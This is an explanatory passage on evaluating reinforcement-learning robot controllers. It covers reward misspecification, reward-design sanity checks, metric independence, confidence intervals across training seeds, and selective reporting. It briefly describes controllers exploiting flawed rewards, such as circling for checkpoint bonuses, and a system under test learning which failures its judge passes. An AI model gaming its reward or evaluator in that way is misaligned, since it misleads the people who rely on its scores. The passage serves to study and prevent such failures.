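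A separate critic trained by fitted Q-evaluation would at least estimate values for the right controller, but it would still have to extrapolate to the 37% of state-action pairs missing from the data. Someone would have to play against the six robots to find out whether any of them was a more enjoyable opponent.

### Why accurate values are not a remedy

Better critics would fix the social robot's score but not the driving benchmark, because even a perfect value function predicts the return under the designed reward and so has all of that reward's faults. A critic that predicted PDMS exactly would give the wrong-way paths almost the same value as the correct ones. Similarly, a critic trained perfectly on Robometer's scores would rate opening the upper drawer nearly as highly as opening the middle one.

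Karwowski and colleagues computed each controller by value iteration, which finds nearly exact values when the environment's rules are known. The critics' value estimates were therefore accurate for the proxy reward, but the true return still fell in about a fifth of the experiments. In the checkpoint example, the robot would only learn to drive in circles sooner if its critic were more accurate.

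Comparing a critic's value estimates with the actual return helps to locate a fault. If a controller behaves badly and its critic predicted far more reward than the controller received, the learning method is a likely cause. If the controller behaves badly but receives a high return that the critic predicted correctly, the fault is in the reward, and more training will not help.

### Checking the reward before training on it

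Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for reward functions, most of which a designer can apply without training a controller. One is to check whether the reward function ranks two outcomes the way people do. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine published driving rewards for which they could do the calculation gave the crash a higher return.

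Another check asks how much risk the reward accepts. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example with returns of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Let p be the chance of success at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6

Under this reward, driving scores higher than not driving even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. Using the same method, Knox and colleagues found that none of the nine published rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

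Other checks are for missing attributes, double counting and loopholes. One common fault, found in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed, was reward shaping. This means adding rewards for behaviour that seems helpful, such as staying near the centre of the lane, to the rewards for the outcomes that matter. They advise defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting both returns.

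Some forms of shaping are safe. If Φ(s) is a number that the designer assigns to each state, such as its closeness to the destination, the safe form adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ = 1, the additions around any closed loop sum to zero because the robot ends where it began. If the checkpoint bonus had taken this form, the robot would have gained no net bonus by driving in circles.

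Knox and colleagues also warn against designing a reward by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the trained controller looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may suit one learning method and one length of training, and its effects with other methods or training lengths are unknown. They argue that changing the reward is justified when the designer learns something about the goal by watching the controller.

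Muslimani and colleagues turn the comparison of outcomes into a score. A person ranks example runs, the reward function ranks them by return, and a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties measures the agreement. The method doesn't require a true reward. In a study with 11 practitioners, participants chose reward functions that led to good controllers 41% more often when they had access to the score, but the study was small and used one simple test environment. The score also depends on the examples. If none of them includes wrong-way driving, PDMS could agree perfectly with a person's ranking, and the third premise would remain untested.

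### What makes a second metric independent

A second metric can test the third premise only if training did not also raise it for reasons unrelated to the goal. Leaving the metric out of the reward does not guarantee this, because repeated selection can also make it a target. For example, some of the reward-design methods never train on the benchmark's score, but they repeatedly keep whichever reward function produced the highest-scoring controller. Using a metric to choose the checkpoint or learning rate has the same effect.

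The metric should also fail in different cases from the reward. Luo and colleagues repeated the drawer experiment with a second video model, RoboReward-8B, as the reward, and wrong-object failures rose by 11.6 points. The two models come from different teams but make the same mistake, so agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring. The drawer positions in the simulator are better evidence because measuring them doesn't involve a camera or a vision model.

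An evaluation metric is often only partly independent of the reward. NAVSIM's newer score adds direction and lane keeping but shares most of its other components with PDMS. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to ReCogDrive-2B's existing plans, the gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019. In the newer benchmark's full test, which also starts the car from altered positions and compares successive plans, ReCogDrive-2B's score went from 0.278 to 0.270, a change too small to distinguish from zero. NoRD's score rose from 0.178 to 0.257, and the two planners were easier to tell apart on tests that differed more from the training target.

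A metric that is independent of the reward can still be inaccurate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate programs for robots, cites a test of 13 vision-language models at detecting failed manipulation. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. If a judge is right 77% of the time on both and only 20% of attempts succeed, it passes 15.4% of attempts correctly and 18.4% wrongly, so more than half of its passes are failures. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rate and whether the system under test can see or query the judge. A program that can query its judge may learn which failures the judge passes, so a metric that was independent at the start of development can lose its independence by the end.

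## Reporting reward, stability and accuracy under shift together

Robots A and B drive identically, so delivery rate alone cannot distinguish them. A joint report lists reward beside the other measures, separately for each region. Suppose the developers ran two training recipes 20 times each, then used a rule set in advance to pick one finished run from the first recipe as A and one from the second as B. Sensors on the fire exits provide an independent task metric, since the reward doesn't use them. The numbers below are illustrative, and sampling error is negligible except in the last row.

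| Measure | A, ordinary | B, ordinary | A, corridor | B, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (share of parcels delivered) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Trips that block no fire exit | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average signed value error | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.75 |
| Average absolute value error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
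| Pairs of actions in the right order | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Training runs that diverged (whole recipe) | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | | |

The two robots receive the same reward. Both also block a fire exit on 40% of corridor trips, which the delivery rate does not measure.

The remaining rows favour different robots for different uses. If the robot calls a human whenever predicted success falls below 0.5, A is better, because B's predictions in the corridor average 0.95. If the robot uses its values only to choose between driving on and reversing, B is better, because its errors are large but nearly equal for the two actions, and it orders them correctly more often. Someone who has to retrain the robot for another building might also prefer B's recipe, which diverged less often, but that preference is tentative even with 20 runs of each recipe. Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability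 that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, yields p = 0.09.

A combined score would hide all of this. Suppose a developer averages four numbers: the delivery rate, one minus the absolute error, the share of correctly ordered pairs and the share of runs that did not diverge. If the corridor counts for 1% of each regional measure, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.91, although B would never call for help in the corridor. If both regions count equally, A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.73. Which robot scores higher depends on the weights, and a buyer could not tell from either set of scores which robot will call for help.

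*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reports a similar dependence in tests with real robots. Four controllers moved objects between bins, and four reasonable summaries of the same completion times gave three different winners. GR00T led on success within 30 seconds and on average time per item, OpenPI on speed relative to a human, and ACT on the chance of beating a human's time. GR00T and OpenPI were too close to tell apart, so changes in their relative order mean little. ACT's move from third to first is more informative, because ACT had more very quick successes but a worse average.

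### Peak scores, final scores and checkpoint choice

The LunarLander tests showed that the highest score among many checkpoints is partly luck. If a robot has a true success rate of 0.5 at all 20 checkpoints and a tester runs 20 episodes at each, the best checkpoint will score about 0.7 on average.

The peak can also be real but temporary. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open a cabinet and reported peak and final success separately. Some methods warmed up on a reward that is easier to learn from before switching to the task's own reward. The shaping method used the old critic's values to smooth the switch. The table shows average results for five methods over eight training seeds, the random numbers that start each training run.

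| Method | Peak success | Final success | Critic instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 | 0.480 |
| Task reward throughout, extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 | not listed |
| Short warm-up, then switch | 0.389 | 0.163 | 0.064 |
| Short warm-up, switch with shaping | 0.314 | 0.036 | 0.077 |
| Switch with a newly initialised critic | 0.258 | 0.142 | 3.113 |

Extra training without a warm-up nearly matches the warm-up's peak success but reaches less than an eighth of its final success. The method with a new critic ranks fourth by peak success and second by final success, but its critic was far less stable than the others. These differences are good reasons to report all three columns. The evidence that the warm-up helps is weaker, since its peak success ranged from 0.033 to 0.655 across seeds and its lead over the first method in peak success had a p-value of 0.305.

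Comparing one method's peak score with another's final score can reverse their ranking. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that the Atari method CURL had appeared better than an older method, DER, because CURL's score came from a protocol involving a maximum. Under the same protocol, DER scored far above CURL.

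Developers can still choose a checkpoint if they use separate data to do so. Wu and colleagues chose their training schedules on one set of seeds and tested them on another. Their held-out result for one family of rewards is 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another, so that figure needs checking.

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, applied the same separation to a language-model agent for computer security tasks. They chose the checkpoint and the reward using generated practice problems, without consulting the final test. They also decided in advance to withhold one family of problems from training. The agent succeeded in 112 of 120 test runs (93.3%), and all eight failures were among the ten runs on the withheld family. That family had only one test scenario, so the result doesn't show whether the agent failed because the problem was unfamiliar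 or because it was hard.

Researchers can overfit a training recipe to a test as easily as they can overfit a checkpoint. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a low-cost robot arm to put a ball in a basket and tested only the final checkpoint of each run. But Cowling discloses choosing one recipe because a pilot model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts on the robot. A second model, trained separately with that recipe and the same demonstrations, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and then 8 of 10.

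### Dropped runs and redrawn regions

Suppose a diverged robot delivers 10% of parcels and every other robot delivers 90%. Recipe A then averages 66% over all 20 runs, and recipe B averages 86%. If the developers drop the diverged runs, both recipes average 90%.

Leaving out one training run can reverse a trend. In Cowling's study, a controller called Diffusion Policy succeeded in 25 of 50 attempts after training on 50 demonstrations, but in only 6 of 30 after training on 100. One of the training seeds in the 100-demonstration group failed all 20 of its attempts. Without that seed, the group's success rate would be 60%, and the extra demonstrations would seem to have helped.

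In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) advise caution in dropping outlier training runs. They compare the practice with experiments on rats, where researchers sometimes exclude animals that perform badly because they know of genes that cause poor performance. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a failed training run.

Some standard statistics drop runs automatically. The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This limits the influence of a few extreme scores, but it also means that up to five diverged runs in 20 would not affect the result. With six diverged runs, recipe A would have an interquartile mean of 0.82 instead of a score of 0.66. The share of diverged runs therefore needs its own row.

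Developers can also make a failure look smaller by redefining the region over which they average the error. If B's developers saw the corridor results and then defined "shifted conditions" as any delivery with a shut door, the corridor might make up only a twentieth of the region. B's average absolute error over the region would then fall from 0.75 to 0.08. Developers can prevent this by fixing the regions before the test, as Normann and colleagues did with their withheld family.

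### Four definitions of collapse on the same runs

In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) continued training a robot controller on seven simulated tasks at once and watched for tasks it stopped being able to do. They decided in advance to count a task as collapsed when its success rate fell below half its starting level. This definition matters because "collapse" here refers to task performance, not value estimates.

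They compared three ways of adding random variation to the robot's actions during training: a fixed amount, an amount that a network learned, and an amount set by a rule. The rule uses the novelty of the situation and the predictions of several critics. Each method had three training seeds. Every 20 training iterations, up to iteration 200, the researchers ran 30 episodes of each task and applied four definitions:

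- **Pooled:** the task is below the threshold on average over the last five tests.
- **Last test:** it is below the threshold in the final test.
- **Sustained:** it is below the threshold in two consecutive tests.
- **Ever:** it is below the threshold in any test.

The table gives the number of collapsed tasks out of seven.

| Method and seed | Pooled | Last test | Sustained | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
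| Fixed, 1337 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Fixed, 2337 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fixed, 3337 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned, 1337 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Learned, 2337 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Learned, 3337 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Rule, 1337 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule, 2337 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule, 3337 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first run, the controller had lost either four tasks or all seven, depending on the definition of collapse. The pooled definition includes tests from before some tasks had fallen, so it can miss a recent loss. The last test better reflects what a user of the final checkpoint would get, but it is noisier. If a task has a true success rate of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.20, a test of 30 episodes will fall below the threshold about 20% of the time. Over ten tests, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will fall below it, and the "ever" definition would then count the task as collapsed.

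Of the three methods, the rule lost the fewest tasks and the learned amount lost the most under all four definitions. The severity of the loss varied with the definition, which matters to anyone deciding whether a controller is fit to use. None of the methods raised overall success above its starting level.

Three seeds per method also limit the conclusion. Even if every run of one method collapsed and no run of the other did, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.10, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three are that extreme. The researchers had 63 combinations of task and seed but don't treat them as independent, since the seven tasks in a run share one network and one training history.

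### Training runs, test episodes and states

More test episodes give a more precise estimate of how often one trained robot delivers its parcels. Claiming that a training method produces robots that deliver 90% of parcels requires more training runs, because runs of the same method can differ. Patterson and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the network's random starting weights and the experience the learner then happens to collect.

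For K training runs with J test episodes each, the standard error of a recipe's average is:

standard error = √(σ²_run / K + σ²_episode / (K × J))

Here σ_run is the standard deviation of true success rates between runs, and σ_episode is the standard deviation of outcomes within a run. Suppose they are 0.10 and 0.30. Five runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 0.047. Increasing the number of episodes per run to 10,000 lowers the standard error only to 0.045, while spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 runs lowers it to 0.026.

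Success rates can vary more between runs than between repeated tests of the same checkpoint. In Yardımcı and Çoğurcu's study, the three runs with fixed noise had late success rates of 0.316, 0.472 and 0.510. Four tests of one unchanged checkpoint had a standard deviation of only 0.0375, so test noise cannot explain most of the spread between runs. Small tests are much noisier. In Cowling's study, two tests of the same checkpoint differed by an average of 2 successes in 10, close to the 1.8 expected from coin flips.

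States within an episode add less information than their number suggests. If a tester records m states in each of n episodes and the errors within an episode have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent states is:

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Twenty corridor trips with 50 states each contain 1,000 predictions. At ρ = 0.8, these carry about as much information as 25 independent predictions, and an interval that ignores this would be more than six times too narrow. Predictions are also dependent in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which an industrial robot does several jobs in a row without a reset. Each job starts from the state the last one left, so the benchmark's guidance is to use whole runs as the statistical unit or to model the dependence.

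| Claim | Independent unit | Suitable interval |
|---|---|---|
| One robot's success rate | Test episode | Wilson interval |
| One critic's average error | Episode, with its states kept together | Bootstrap over episodes |
| A recipe's average success | Training run | t interval over run averages |
| How often a recipe diverges | Training run | Wilson interval |
| Success on new objects | Object | Bootstrap over objects |

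The Wilson interval is a standard interval for proportions that works well in small samples. A bootstrap draws units at random with replacement, recalculates the result, repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. A t interval accounts for having few runs by extending further each way from the average, by 2.78 standard errors for five runs and 4.30 for three, instead of 1.96.

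Papers use the word "seed" for different things, so it can be unclear which kind of variation an interval covers. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) runs each model with three seeds, which change the simulator and action sampling but not the training. The paper warns against treating the resulting spread as a confidence interval. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026), a seed is a test configuration, such as an arrangement of objects.

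### The guidance and how far researchers follow it

For a 2021 study, Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of runs to imitate published experiments. Most papers on this benchmark used three or five runs, but reliable comparisons of median scores needed roughly 50 to 100. The researchers recommended reporting intervals instead of single averages, plotting the full distribution of scores, and publishing every individual run.

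Recent robotics papers follow this advice unevenly. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. Ten to twenty trials per condition was typical. *HABIT* (2026) used 20 trials per condition without error bars, citing the burden of running more physical trials.

Repeated training is even rarer when each run is resource-intensive. *RoboSeed* (2026) audits the evidence behind robot models and found that none of the models it evaluated had complete results from three independent training seeds. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) reports Wilson intervals but uses only one training seed per condition, because each run takes hours on a real robot. Its intervals therefore apply only to the controllers it trained and cannot show whether the method would work as well if training were repeated.

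*Intercepting the Future* (2026) tests five training seeds with 100 simulated episodes each and calculates its standard error from the five seed averages, not from the 500 episodes. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports the spread across three training seeds and, separately, intervals for the test episodes. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes the standard deviation, which describes how much runs differ, from the confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about their average.

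These papers are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often studies follow the guidance. They do show that the guidance is practical in simulation, and that cost is the usual reason for departing from it on real robots.

### The cost of extra runs

Precise success rates take many trials. According to *RoboLab* (2026), ten trials give an interval of about ±30 percentage points for a success rate near 50%, and 100 trials give about ±10. Arkhangelskiy puts the number needed for ±5 points at about 380. Small tests can also produce a misleading ranking. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

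Testers can save effort by measuring errors only as precisely as the decision requires. Thirty staged trips are enough to detect B's error of 0.75, which affects when the robot should call for help. It would take over 250 trips to distinguish A's error of 0.05 from zero, and the result would not affect that decision.

Evaluations can also record more than success or failure. Arkhangelskiy compared the full distributions of completion times and, with 25 to 30 trials per object, could reliably distinguish two pairs of closely matched controllers that tests based on success within a time limit could not. But the distribution test only shows that two controllers differ, so a separate measure is needed to tell which is better.

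Sequential tests stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites one that needs up to 32% fewer trials for the same reliability. The statistical method has to account for the stopping rule, because a tester who checks an ordinary p-value after every trial gets many chances to find a false difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) therefore calls for any test that stops early to use a confidence sequence, which stays valid under repeated checking.

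### Many metrics and selective reporting

A longer report gives its writer more results to choose from. If robots A and B did not really differ, 13 independent comparisons like those in their table would still produce at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level about 49% of the time. A developer could then put that result in the headline and leave the rest in an appendix.

Reporting reward alone would avoid this problem only by hiding the error in the corridor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that papers also report uncertainty, failures and robustness under distribution shift. A better answer to selective reporting is to fix the choices before testing. For robots that use their values to call for help, the plan might be:

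1. The main comparison is absolute value error in the side corridor.
2. Door sensors, not the results, determine which trips count as corridor trips.
3. The developers test the last checkpoint of each run.
4. They run each recipe 20 times and count every run.
5. A run has diverged if its average prediction exceeds 10, when no return can exceed 1.

The developers would still publish every other row, but they would base their claim only on the main comparison. To claim several differences, they would need a stricter threshold for each. They can also include results that prompt a new question, as long as they label them. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) labels every unplanned analysis as exploratory.

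Yardımcı and Çoğurcu's study shows the benefit of such a plan. Fixed noise lost 5 of 21 tasks by the pooled definition and 13 of 21 by the "ever" definition, so a supporter and a critic of fixed noise could each have picked a convenient figure. They named the pooled definition as the main one in advance and published the results for all four definitions. A user who intends to install the final checkpoint still has good reason to look at the last test instead of the pooled result.
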